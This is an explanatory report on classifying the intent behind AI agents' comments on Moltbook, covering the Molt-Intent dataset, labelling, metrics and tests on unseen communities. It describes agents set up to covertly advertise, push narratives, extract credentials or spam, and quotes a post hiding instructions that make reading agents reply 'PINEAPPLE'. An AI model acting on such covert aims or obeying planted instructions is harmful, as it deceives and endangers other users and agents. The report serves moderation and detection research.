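# Detecting the intent behind comments written by AI agents, in communities seen and unseen during training

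## Comments written by AI agents, and what it means to detect their intent

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to act on its own under instructions from a human operator. Agents now read posts, write comments and answer each other in online discussions, usually without a person checking each message before it is posted. Most of their comments look harmless, but an operator can tell an agent to recommend a product without sounding like an advertisement, or to get passwords out of other participants during what looks like routine talk about work. The people who run the platform see the comment but not the instruction, so detecting the comment's intent means inferring its purpose from what they can see.

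Nobody can read millions of comments by hand, so moderation relies on a classifier, a program that labels each comment "benign" or "malicious". Its builders train it on examples from some communities and then run it in others, where the subjects, jargon and tricks differ. What it learned in a cryptocurrency forum may not help in a travel forum. There is little direct evidence on whether it does, and most of it comes from one synthetic dataset, Molt-Intent. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled this dataset on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

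### How an agent comes to post a comment

An operator steers an agent mainly through its system prompt, the private instructions that the language model receives first. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) report in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that operators on Moltbook typically use the system prompt to specify an identity, interests, a writing style and some norms of behaviour. These instructions apply to every interaction the agent has. An operator can add a hidden purpose to the same prompt in one sentence.

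To join Moltbook, the operator points the agent at a public "skill file", a page of instructions for registering and posting. Moltbook then issues an access key and a link for claiming the account. To claim it, the owner must confirm an e-mail address and post a verification code on X, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis of the platform in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The agent can then run on a timer. Moltbook's documentation recommends a visit every 30 minutes to check notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote. When a visit leads to a comment, the model generates the text on the operator's computer or server, using the thread and the system prompt. The software then sends the platform the finished text but not the system prompt.

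AI agents sometimes post part of their instructions or drafts by mistake. Exame found 651 comments on popular posts that appeared to contain such text, some of them opening with a note that the user wants something short and genuine. Moderators can hardly rely on these slips, because an operator with something to hide has a strong reason to prevent them.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a deliberate copy of Reddit, the discussion site. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, whose names start with a prefix (m/crypto, m/coding, m/philosophy), and they comment on posts and reply to one another's comments. People may only watch (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*). Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Comments outnumber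 posts by more than four to one, so a moderation scheme that works only on posts misses most of the traffic.

The agents also wander. Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with their namesakes on Reddit during the two weeks after launch, and found that 33.8% of the agents wrote in two or more of the five, against 0.5% of the Reddit users. (Part of the gap may come from those five communities being a much larger slice of early Moltbook than of Reddit.)

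On 10 March 2026, Meta said it was acquiring Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and hiring its founders. The Associated Press story, published by Fortune as *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), also describes OpenClaw, the agent software on which Moltbook grew. OpenClaw runs on the owner's device, where it can open files and connect to messaging apps. This makes manipulative comments more dangerous, because their readers are also agents and some of them have access to things worth stealing.

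Judging by an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Meta wanted a registry that ties each agent to a human owner. A moderator could use such a registry to find out whom to hold responsible for an agent, but not what the agent is trying to do.

The platform was still running nearly seven months later, on 1 October 2026, when Exame found 2.92 million registered agents, not many more than the 2.6 million that Li and colleagues reported for February. Only 214,000 of the 2.92 million were verified and linked to a person. Moltbook listed over 33,000 communities, but 80% of the posts in Exame's sample for June to September were in "general", and ten accounts had written 52% of the sample. Posts about building agents rose from 15.7% of the sample in the early phase to 27.6%, while posts touching on consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%.

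No classifier's training set will cover 33,000 communities, but most of them must be nearly inactive, so the number overstates the problem of unseen communities. But when a platform's subjects change this much within months, even comments in a familiar community can come to differ from the examples the classifier learned from.

Machine-written comments also appear on sites built for people. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 51 Reddit communities for machine-written text from 2022 to 2024. By their deliberately cautious count, the share was marginal overall but reached 8.46% of the longer comments in r/teenagers in February 2023. A teenager pasting from a chatbot also produces machine-written text, so these figures don't show how much of it came from programs acting on their own.

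### One comment, four questions

Take an invented case. In m/crypto an agent has posted about its owner losing access to some coins when a phone broke, and another agent replies:

> We went through this last spring. Moved everything to Pinemark afterwards, mainly because recovery doesn't depend on the handset. Whichever app you choose, write the recovery phrase on paper before you do anything else.

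In this example, Pinemark is a wallet app, a program for holding cryptocurrency. The reply could have come from an agent with a system prompt to help others store coins safely, which mentions Pinemark because its owner uses it. It could also have come from an agent with a system prompt to steer readers towards Pinemark without ever sounding promotional, because Pinemark's maker pays the agent's operator. The advice about paper is sound in both cases. If anything, the advertiser has more reason to include it, because it makes the recommendation look disinterested. Some of the agents that Al-Lawati and colleagues created for m/crypto do have instructions to advertise external wallets covertly.

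A classifier that receives only the text of the reply must give both agents the same label, because its input is identical, so it must be wrong about one of them. Neither more training data nor a larger model would help with this pair. The classifier can still choose the label that is correct more often for similar comments. If most of them come from advertisers, flagging them all produces fewer errors than flagging none, but the sincere agent's comment is wrongly flagged.

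Several other questions about the reply sound similar to the question of intent but have clear answers. One is whether a machine wrote it. A machine did in both cases, so the answer cannot separate the two agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the question hardly needs asking, though people have posted there too. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* recounts how weak security let people pose as agents, and how human users staged some of the most famous posts. Moltbook can now require a "reverse captcha", a test meant to admit machines and keep people out, but Exame points out that a person can set up a program that solves it and publishes whatever that person likes.

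The text contains no threats or insults, so a filter for abusive content would let it through whatever the agent's intent. Al-Lawati and colleagues assume that their moderation system starts with such a filter, and they assess intent only for comments that pass it. The sincere agent could also cause harm without intending to, if Pinemark turned out to lose people's money. The Molt-Intent labels do not cover benign instructions that accidentally lead to harm, as their creators acknowledge.

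Whether the reply breaks a community rule depends on the rules of m/crypto. A ban on naming products would apply to both agents, while a ban on undisclosed advertising would apply to only one, and a moderator would have to work out the comment's purpose to enforce the second ban. Many comments and posts with no hidden aim also break rules. When Al-Lawati and colleagues surveyed real Moltbook posts, they first had a language model, GPT-5-mini, act as a strict but fair moderator and approve or reject each post on its relevance, quality, safety and fit with the community's theme. A rambling, off-topic post could fail that check even if it was innocent.

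The two agents differ only in what their comments are for, which is what intent means here. Molt-Intent counts genuine participation as benign and four other aims (subtle promotion, narrative pushing, elicitation and spam) as malicious. A detector of machine-written text, an abuse filter and a rule checker could each work perfectly and still not distinguish the helpful agent from the paid one. It is still tempting to use them in place of intent detection, because a reader can judge abuse and rule-breaking from the text alone but often can't judge intent that way.

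### Why comments are harder to read than posts

A comment usually relies on the post above it to set out the subject. Comments also tend to be shorter than posts. In Molt-Intent's test sets, posts average 187 to 189 words and comments 79 to 87, so the average comment has less than half as much text that could contain traces of its purpose.

The same limit applies to detecting machine-written text. La Cava and colleagues discarded every text shorter than 250 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) because detection becomes more reliable as texts get longer. This left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments, under a quarter, and 2.1 million of 4.1 million posts, a little over half. By the usual rule of thumb of four tokens to three English words, an average Molt-Intent comment is between 105 and 116 tokens long, so the cutoff would have excluded it. Inferring intent may need more or less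 text than detecting machine authorship. Still, good results on posts do not show that a method for either task works on comments.

Length is only part of the difficulty, because a comment's intent also depends on the post it replies to. The wallet reply answers a post asking how to store coins but would be spam under a post on the philosophy of memory. *Interaction Theater* (2026), a study of Moltbook comments, distinguishes on-topic comments, off-topic ones, generic affirmation and spam, and a reader can hardly apply those categories without seeing the post. One of its examples of spam, an offer to explain why some agents have more than 10,000 followers, appears under a post about narrative identity, the stories people tell about themselves. The same comment might pass as a contribution under a post on building an audience.

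So it matters how much of the thread a classifier receives. In the Molt-Intent experiments, every method gets the community's name, the comment, and the title of the post it replies to, but not the post's body. For the wallet reply, a classifier would have only the title to tell it whether anybody had asked for a recommendation, and "Lost my phone, what now?" doesn't make that clear.

### How a test of a classifier works

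A classifier learns from labelled examples, called its training data. Its builders then test it on other comments, and what the test can show depends on where those comments come from. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new comments from communities represented in the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differ from the training data in some stated way. To test a classifier on unseen communities, its builders use comments from communities left out of the training data.

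Suppose the training data contain many covert wallet advertisements from m/crypto. The classifier may learn to treat the word "wallet" as a sign of malice. That will keep working on new comments from m/crypto, so a classifier that has learned nothing else can still get a good ID score. In a travel community, however, it would miss covert advertisements for booking sites and flag harmless comments about stolen wallets.

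Scoring starts from four counts. The numbers below are invented, for a test on 1,000 comments of which 200 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Benign | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious comments that the classifier flags: 120 of 200, or 60%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign comments that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision looks at the flags themselves and asks how many are right: 120 of 160, or 75%. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean,

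F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 by flagging nearly everything (perfect recall, poor precision when most comments are benign) or by flagging only the two or three most blatant cases. When a classifier also has to name the specific aim, researchers often report macro-F1, which is the F1 of each class averaged with equal weight, so that a rare aim counts as much as a common one.

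Most classifiers give each comment a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold never increases the FPR or recall, and may lower both. La Cava and colleagues set theirs at 0.99, accepting that they would miss machine-written text in order to avoid accusing human authors. Al-Lawati and colleagues, who study intent, also regard wrongly flagging a benign agent as worse than missing a malicious one, which is a reason to look at the FPR before the F1.

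Another weakness of precision and F1 is that they depend on the base rate, the share of all comments that are malicious. If the same classifier, with its recall of 60% and FPR of 5%, is used in a community where only 20 comments in 1,000 are malicious, it flags 12 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 benign ones. Precision drops from 75% to about 20% and F1 from 0.67 to 0.30, even though the classifier's recall and FPR are unchanged. Anyone comparing F1 between two communities needs to know the base rate in both to avoid mistaking a change in the mix of comments for a change in the classifier.

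## Labelling intent when the agent's instructions are hidden

A classifier learns from labelled comments, but for a comment like the wallet reply, only the operator knows the right label. Researchers can write the agent's instructions themselves, so they know its aim in advance and can give the comment an assigned label. Or they can collect real posts and comments and have a person or a language model judge each one, which gives an annotated label. The two labels can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. If the wallet reply came from an advertiser, its assigned label is malicious, but a careful reader might still annotate it as benign.

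### How Molt-Intent came about

Before assigning the labels in Molt-Intent, Al-Lawati and colleagues wanted a list of aims that fits what agents do on Moltbook. They started from five generic aims found in research on online behaviour: informing, socialising, presenting oneself, persuading and deceiving. They then had GPT-5-mini make two passes through real posts from seven communities (m/general, m/blesstheirhearts, m/tech, m/coding, m/trading, m/crypto and m/usdc).

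The first pass was the approve-or-reject decision described earlier, with a short explanation for each post. In the second, the model received everything one agent had posted in one community, in order, along with the notes from the first pass. It sorted the posts into clusters with a common purpose, labelled each cluster benign or malicious, and picked one or more of the generic aims for it. It also guessed the system prompt behind each cluster in two or three sentences. It had instructions to be conservative, and to treat a change of agenda after a period of normal behaviour as a strong sign of malice.

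Human annotators read the clusters together with the guessed prompts. They kept the behaviours that appeared across communities and replaced the generic aims with five intent types. People also checked samples of the model's output at both stages, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with it.

| Intent type | Label | What the agent is doing | Training comments | Test comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
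| Organic contribution | Benign | Taking part in the discussion for its own sake | 120 | 1,134 |
| Subtle promotion | Malicious | Steering readers to something it benefits from, without seeming to advertise | 21 | 249 |
| Narrative pushing | Malicious | Advancing an ideological or political agenda while sounding balanced | 21 | 210 |
| Elicitation | Malicious | Getting others to reveal keys, credentials or settings, or to take some action, while sounding routine | 24 | 201 |
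| Spam | Malicious | Posting unsolicited material unrelated to the community while sounding helpful | 3 | 249 |

So the list of types is based on a model's guesses about prompts that nobody on the research team had seen. This limits which intents the types can represent, though it doesn't make the assigned labels wrong, because the researchers later wrote their own prompts. If an agent on Moltbook hid its aim so well that GPT-5-mini took it for an ordinary participant, that aim was unlikely to make the list.

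Once the types were settled, GPT-5 wrote the personas, which are system prompts that give a test agent a role and an intent. Each persona is tailored to a particular community. For instance, a subtle-promotion agent in m/coding recommends closed-source tools. The malicious personas instruct the agent to pursue its aim covertly and never to name its community. GPT-5.1 then checked whether each persona expressed the intended aim and fitted the community, and the researchers discarded any that failed either check.

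To produce each comment, the researchers gave a persona to a small open language model, showed it a real Moltbook post from the persona's community and told it to respond. The three models were Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each persona in the training set ran on one of them, chosen at random, while each persona in the test sets ran on all three. If every test persona wrote one comment per model, as the counts suggest, the 2,043 test comments come from 681 personas. A margin of error is better calculated by resampling personas than comments, because three models following the same instructions will often respond in similar ways.

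GPT-5.1 rejected personas that didn't fit their community, which removed most of the spammers, because a spammer's comments by definition have nothing to do with the community. The researchers ran the procedure again for spam alone, without requiring fit, and added the results only to the test sets. A classifier trained on Molt-Intent comments therefore has three examples of spam to learn from and is tested on 249. The added spam also makes the share of malicious comments higher in the test sets (44%) than in the training set (37%). Without the spam, the two shares would be almost equal.

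Al-Lawati and colleagues tell their moderation system that a spammer's goal is to post the same few irrelevant offers as often as possible. Someone reading a single comment can see that it is irrelevant but can't see how often the agent has posted it.

### What an assigned label guarantees

The label guarantees only that the agent had a certain instruction when it wrote the comment. GPT-5.1 checked the personas, but the procedure includes no check on whether the comments acted on them. For example, an agent with an elicitation persona, instructed to collect access keys, might see a post asking whether agents dream and reply with two friendly paragraphs about dreaming. It may be building trust before it asks for anything, or it may be a small model that has lost track of its instructions. Either way, the dataset labels the comment "malicious, elicitation", and no reader could find a reason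 for that label in the text.

The label is still right for finding malicious agents, but it causes problems for a classifier of comments, starting with training. The classifier has to find some difference between this comment and the benign ones, and any difference it finds will probably be accidental.

In testing, comments like this put a ceiling on recall. Let *u* be the share of malicious comments that carry no trace of their aim, meaning that they resemble benign comments in every way a classifier could use. The classifier will flag them exactly as often as it flags benign comments, so

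recall ≤ (1 − *u*) + *u* × FPR.

Suppose, hypothetically, that *u* were 30% and the false-positive rate 5%. No classifier of comments could then find more than 71.5% of the malicious ones. Nobody has measured *u* for Molt-Intent, so if a classifier finds half of the malicious comments, we can't tell how many of the rest could have been found.

Researchers can at least make sure that any difference in the text comes from the agent's aim. Al-Lawati and colleagues also test their method on SE-VSim, a set of simulated LinkedIn conversations in which an agent poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding officer and tries to extract personal, financial or proprietary information. The benign conversations in that set use the same role prompt with the malicious goal removed, so if the two recruiters write differently, the goal is the most likely reason. The description of Molt-Intent includes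 no such pairing, so its benign and malicious personas may differ in other respects too.

### Labels from reading real posts

Assigned labels exist only for agents that researchers have set up. To label the agents already on Moltbook, someone has to read what they wrote, and the researchers who have done this labelled harm rather than intent.

The most carefully documented of these labels come from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*. They collected 44,411 posts from Moltbook's first five days and drew a random sample of 381 for two trained annotators, who gave each post one of nine topics and one of five "toxicity" levels: safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative or malicious. The annotators began with 100 posts, which they labelled independently. To measure agreement the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

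κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa's discount for chance agreement matters when most posts are harmless. If two annotators each call 90% of posts benign, they will agree on 82% of them even if they label at random. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

In the pilot, annotators agreed much more on a post's topic (kappa 0.82) than on its toxicity level (0.44). They went through their disagreements, rewrote the definitions and labelled the same 100 posts again, which raised the kappa for toxicity to 0.75. Some of that gain must come from having just discussed those posts, so the more trustworthy figure is the 0.71 they reached on the rest of the sample with the definitions fixed. This is good evidence that clear definitions make judgements of harm repeatable, but not that the judgements are right about intent, since two people can agree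 that the wallet reply is safe and both be wrong.

GPT-5.2 labelled the same 381 posts and matched the annotators on 350 of them (91.86%). It then labelled nearly all of the collection. It classed 1.43% of posts as malicious. At that rate, a random sample of 381 would contain about five malicious posts, so the 91.86% match is almost no evidence of how well the model recognises them.

A larger security study, 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), covers 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. A language model first separated out the benign posts, then sorted the rest into toxic, manipulative and malicious, using definitions very close to those of Jiang and colleagues. It labelled 18.28% of the posts as harmful. Specialists reviewed about 400 posts and revised the model's instructions as they went, so the review served more to improve the labelling than to test it, and 10a Labs reports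 no agreement rate. The specialists disagreed with the model most often over the manipulative category, which makes up 70% of the posts labelled harmful. 10a Labs warns that this category may include too many posts.

The malicious category is better supported, because a cybersecurity specialist read the posts that the model had labelled malicious. This review provides evidence about precision but not recall, since nobody did a comparable search for malicious posts among the 186,891 that the model had labelled benign.

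*Form Without Function* (2026) extends the labels of Jiang and colleagues to 2.49 million items, 2.1 million of them comments. Its method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. The researchers computed twenty reference points for each label from the posts already labelled, then gave each new item the label of the nearest point.

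| | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs | *Form Without Function* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items labelled | 44,376 posts | 228,684 posts | 2.49 million posts and comments |
| Period (2026) | 27–31 January | 28 January–13 February | late January–9 March |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| All harmful | 18.6% | 18.3% | 27.6% |

The first two totals are both about 18%, but their breakdowns differ. The toxic share in the second column is about a third of that in the first, and the manipulative share is nearly double. Part of this may be real change, since the two studies cover different periods. Still, the breakdowns differ too much for the similar totals to establish "about 18%" as a fact about Moltbook.

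The third column needs even more caution. Every label gets twenty reference points however rare it is, so "malicious", with 633 labelled posts to learn from, has as many as "safe", with 32,399. The method doesn't account for malicious items being rare, which may be one reason why their share is five times as high as in the other studies. It can't be the only reason, because the toxic share went down. *Form Without Function* also says that two human experts produced the 44,376 starting labels, which were validated with GPT-5.1. According to Jiang and colleagues, however, the annotators read only 381 posts and GPT-5.2 labelled the full set. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* (2026), the card published with the data, also credits GPT-5.2. On that account, *Form Without Function* derived its millions of labels from a set in which people had read only 381 posts.

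*Form Without Function* finds that only 19.9% of the comments it labels malicious reply to a post also labelled malicious. If these labels are even roughly right, labellers can't simply give a comment the same label as the post it replies to.

Duplicates can also distort such counts. 10a Labs traced 7,179 posts to two accounts that flooded Moltbook on 31 January, at one point posting about 5,000 times in a minute. If the model marked all of these posts as harmful, the two accounts wrote 17% of the harmful posts in the study.

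Keyword matching needs fewer resources than these methods but is worse at distinguishing attacks from discussion of attacks. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It classed 28.7% of the posts as related to safety. A narrower set of patterns found 15,915 attacks, which the paper puts at about 4% of all content, though its own counts give 3.3%. One example, a post called "AI Agent Security Research", contained hidden instructions telling any agent that read them to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and its username. The post would look the same whether its author was looking for easy victims or, as the title suggests, studying how many agents obey strangers.

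Labels can depend heavily on the model that produces them. In February 2026, an independent analyst withdrew a finding about Moltbook for this reason. The analyst had asked a language model whether each of 1,000 posts displayed any of 48 safety-relevant traits, and had reported that about half showed a desire for self-improvement. When the analyst reran the analysis with other models, the figures for several traits moved by 20 to 30%, and the analyst could no longer tell which part was signal. The analyst had no human-labelled set to check the models against, and later wrote that spending a day making one would have caught the error before publication.

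Better checking would make all these labels more consistent, but they would still describe only visible harm. Jiang and colleagues reserve their top level for "explicit malicious intent or illegal acts", whereas in Molt-Intent the definition of every malicious type includes sounding helpful, routine, even-handed or unpromotional. The better an agent follows such a persona, the more likely an annotator using the harm codebook is to mark its comment as safe. Even Jiang and colleagues' promotion category, which covers 10% of the posts in their data, means open announcements of projects and releases. The 18.28% therefore does not estimate how many posts have a hidden aim, because it includes open insults and leaves out covert advertising that went unnoticed. 10a Labs acknowledges this limit, describing its labels as a model's assessments of content risk rather than as verified intent.

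### Do private instructions make intent unknowable?

Al-Lawati and colleagues call the identification of intent inherently subjective because an observer has to infer it from behaviour, citing a 2024 article on intent in moderation by Wang, Koneru and colleagues. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that no classifier, however good, could recover what lies behind a single post, because people are allowed to configure agents in private.

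They argue that an observer can't tell from a post's text, time, community, votes and replies whether it came from the agent's own reasoning or carried out a human's instructions. For any post that an agent wrote on its own, an operator could have told an agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time, and the result could have looked identical to the observer. They state this as a conjecture, and they treat the two-way split as a simplification of a continuum from vague guidance to exact dictation.

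Their abstract describes intent as non-identifiable, but the conjecture is about whether a human directed the post, which is a different question. In the wallet example, both agents follow a human's instructions, so an observer who knew for certain that a human had directed the reply still wouldn't know its purpose. An agent could also, at least in principle, write a manipulative comment without anyone telling it to.

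In practice, some activity on agents' accounts is neither the agent's own idea nor its operator's. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with an access key could post on behalf of any registered agent, in which case the agent's system prompt has no bearing on the post. Moltbook also gives agents instructions, in files that they fetch from its server. Around 1 March it added a rule against posting merely because some time had passed, and *Form Without Function* found that the daily number of posts fell by 48% in the few days of data that remained. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that platforms which disclose system prompts could partly settle the question of origin, and they seem right that disclosure would not settle it fully.

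The same construction does carry over to intent, though, as the wallet reply has already illustrated. It rules out certainty, but it does not make the two explanations equally likely. What an observer needs is how often each kind of agent writes such a comment. Write *b* for the base rate of malicious comments, *m* for the share of malicious comments that are like this one, and *n* for the share of benign comments that are. Bayes' rule then gives

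P(malicious | comment) = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*n*).

Suppose that 10% of the comments in a community come from covert advertisers, and that 30% of the advertisers' comments name a particular wallet app, compared with 2% of everyone else's. A comment that names the app then has a 62.5% chance of being an advertisement. A benign agent could have written it, consistent with the conjecture, but a moderator would be foolish to ignore it. The probability would stay at 10% only if both groups named the app at the same rate. Doctors rely on similar evidence, since few symptoms are unique to one disease.

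The conjecture does point to a real problem, because estimating *m* and *n* requires comments whose intent is known, and real Moltbook data has none. Molt-Intent can provide estimates for its own personas running on three small models, but whether real operators' agents behave similarly is an open question. Operators can also push *m* towards *n* by writing more cautious prompts, but this makes their agents less effective. For example, an advertiser will sell very few wallets if its agent talks about them exactly as everyone else does.

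Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception to their conjecture. If an agent responds to a news event faster than any human could have written and sent an instruction, it probably acted on its own. This exception doesn't help with labelling intent, because an operator can give instructions in advance. For example, an operator can tell an agent in January to recommend Pinemark whenever somebody reports a lost phone, and in March the agent will do so within seconds.

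### A labelling procedure

Labellers can avoid most of these problems, though this takes some reading. The first step is to decide whether a label records that the agent had a malicious instruction or that the comment gives a reader grounds to suspect one. These belong in separate columns. In synthetic data, the instruction is known from the start, but readers still have to judge whether the comment gives grounds for suspicion. In data from a real platform, usually only the readers' judgement is available, and calling it "intent" without qualification invites misuse.

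The next step is to write definitions that settle borderline cases, such as whether an unrequested recommendation without a link counts as subtle promotion, or whether asking which version of a program another agent runs is elicitation or a sensible question about a bug. Two people should then label about 100 comments independently, seeing exactly what the classifier will see. They should discuss their disagreements and revise the definitions, as Jiang and colleagues' annotators did. After that, they should measure agreement again on comments they haven't discussed. The report should give kappa for each intent type as well as overall, since the overall figure can be high when agreement is good on spam but poor on narrative pushing.

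At a rate of 1.43%, labellers would have to read about 7,000 random posts to find 100 malicious ones. They can read fewer if a rough classifier scores every post and they sample a larger share of the high scorers. Recording the share sampled at each score level lets them estimate the prevalence afterwards. They also need to read some low scorers to find malicious posts the classifier misses. Near-duplicates should be removed before sampling so that a flood of posts from two accounts doesn't fill the sample.

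Labellers also need a "cannot tell" option, which none of the codebooks above has. Without it they will mark the wallet reply benign because it looks fine, and the classifier will learn that well-written covert advertising is benign. It is best to compute kappa twice, once with "cannot tell" as a category and once on only the comments where both labellers reached a verdict. The second figure will usually be higher because it leaves out the hard cases, so it shouldn't be reported alone. Comments whose intent nobody can determine should be kept out of the training set, but they are still worth running through the finished classifier. If it flags many of them with high confidence, it is relying on something the labellers didn't accept as evidence.

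The same exercise on Molt-Intent would give a rough estimate of *u*. Two people would read a few hundred of its comments with the assigned labels hidden, and the share of malicious comments they call benign or undecidable would estimate the share that carry no trace. This estimate would probably be too high, because a classifier may pick up regularities that people overlook. Researchers could then report recall separately for the malicious comments that the readers identified and for the rest.

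If a language model will label the remaining thousands of comments, researchers should first have at least two different models label the sample that people read, and report the models' agreement for each type of intent. If a category's size changes by 20 or 30% depending on the model, its definition needs more work before anyone trains on the labels.

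## Building a test on communities the classifier has not seen

To estimate how well a classifier would do in a travel community it has not seen, its builders can keep every labelled comment from m/travel out of the training data and test on those. Most of the work is then finding what the training and test comments still have in common. For example, an agent that advertises covertly in m/travel may also do so in m/crypto, and its comments there stay in the training data. If the classifier then catches the agent in m/travel, it may have recognised the agent's writing rather than the advertising.

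### Three ways to split the data

A random split shuffles all the comments and sets some aside for testing, often 20%. Nearly every community ends up on both sides, as does nearly every agent that comments often. *Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level* (Matyjaszek, 2026) used a random split to train and test a detector of automated accounts, and the best model reached an F1 of 0.998. The full dataset has 23,662 bot comments from only 411 accounts, an average of 58 each, and the paper describes no step that keeps an account's comments on one side. Many of the test comments must therefore have come from bots the model had already seen. A random split can show that the labels are learnable and how well the classifier handles comments like those it trained on, but it provides almost no evidence of how the classifier would perform in new communities.

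A fixed held-out set is a group of whole communities that the builders choose before training and never train on. For example, the test set of *MoMoE* (2025), a system that assists Reddit's moderators, is 30 subreddits drawn at random from a larger collection, excluding those used for training. Everyone who uses the same held-out set can compare results directly, and each method needs training only once. But the result depends on which communities are in the set. If the builders pick communities that resemble the training data, the classifier will look better than it is. Repeated use also makes the set less reliable, because builders who check their score after every change gradually fit their choices to it.

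In leave-one-community-out testing, each community takes a turn as the test set while the classifier trains on all the others. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) used this design to predict which Reddit users would leave after a moderation decision, training on 14 banned subreddits and testing on the fifteenth, 15 times over. The design gives a score for each community as well as an average, so it shows where the classifier fails. It requires one training run per community, and the runs share most of their training data, so the scores are not independent. The design also can't reveal whether the classifier depends on something all the communities share. For example, if one language model wrote all the comments, the scores won't show whether the classifier works only on that model's comments.

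Whichever design they use, the builders must choose the threshold and other settings without looking at the test communities, normally by using a third portion of the data, the validation set. For a test on unseen communities, the validation set should also consist of communities absent from training, since the settings that work best on familiar communities may not be best elsewhere. Its comment authors should be absent from training too. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), for example, includes each user in only one of its three portions.

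### The precedent in bot detection

Researchers studying automated Twitter accounts faced this problem years before Moltbook. For *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) collected more than 20 groups of bots, including fake followers, job spammers and accounts that posted only quotations from Star Wars novels. Their classifier was over 97% accurate on a random split. They then removed one group at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on that group, a procedure they called "Leave One Botnet Out".

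With 500 accounts from each group, the classifier found on average 57.51% of the bots in a group it had never seen. It found 98.14% in a group that lured people to blacklisted websites, but only 0.71% in a group that retweeted an Italian politician. These figures are recall, because the test set for each run contained only bots. The paper compares the average with 94.29% for a classifier that had trained on the group, but that figure hardly varies between groups and may be overall accuracy rather than recall. A follow-up experiment gives a safer comparison, with recall averaging about 58% across the 13 groups in its results when training included no examples of the group, and 92% when it included 256.

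The follow-up also shows that if a few members of a supposedly unseen group slip into the training data, the test score can be almost entirely wrong. For the politician's retweeters, adding eight accounts to the training data raised recall from 0.8% to 72%. For one group of traditional spammers, adding eight accounts raised it only from 1.7% to 10.5%.

Later studies instead trained bot detectors on one community and tested them on others. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) used an algorithm to divide one network of accounts into ten densely connected clusters, and found that detectors trained on labelled accounts generalised poorly from one cluster to another. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) reports that detectors transferred better between communities when their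 training data included bots that had learned to evade detection.

Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, held out whole datasets. They trained on 13 older collections and tested on two newer ones, one of which contains bots run by language models. On that collection, an ordinary fine-tuned model averaged a macro-F1 of 70.4% over five training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points. A method that penalises the model for retaining information about which dataset an account came from reached 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. On the other collection the gain was under four points. A single run of the ordinary model could have given a score far from its average, so a test on unseen communities needs several training runs as well as several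 communities.

### What leaks across the boundary

The best-documented leak on Moltbook is the same agent writing in more than one community. Goyal and colleagues found that about a third of agents wrote in more than one of the five communities they compared, while hardly any Reddit users did. Reddit's far larger population does not explain the difference, since only 2.35% did so even among the 5,042 most active Reddit authors, a group as large as the whole Moltbook sample. Across 4,257 Moltbook communities, Zerhoudi and colleagues put the share at 27.9%, against a human baseline of 7.5%. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found only 14.4% over a longer period, possibly because they counted many accounts set up for a single purpose. Builders should therefore measure the overlap in their own data, counting comments as well as agents, because a few agents can write much of the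 text. In the data of Goyal and colleagues, the top 1% of agents, about 50 of them, wrote 47.7% of it.

Overlap matters only if a classifier can recognise an agent from its writing, and a very simple one can. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies to say which of the 50 most active agents had written a text. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for 50 Reddit users and 2% for guessing. Busy agents provide more text to learn from, so the researchers repeated the test with ten texts per agent and still got 80.0% (an appendix gives 75.2%). Accuracy was 48.6% with only eight features of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, so removing topic words doesn't hide who is writing.

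An intent classifier can exploit this because all comments written under the same instructions get the same label. Once it has learned that a certain style belongs to an advertiser, it can label that agent's comments in any community without detecting anything promotional in them.

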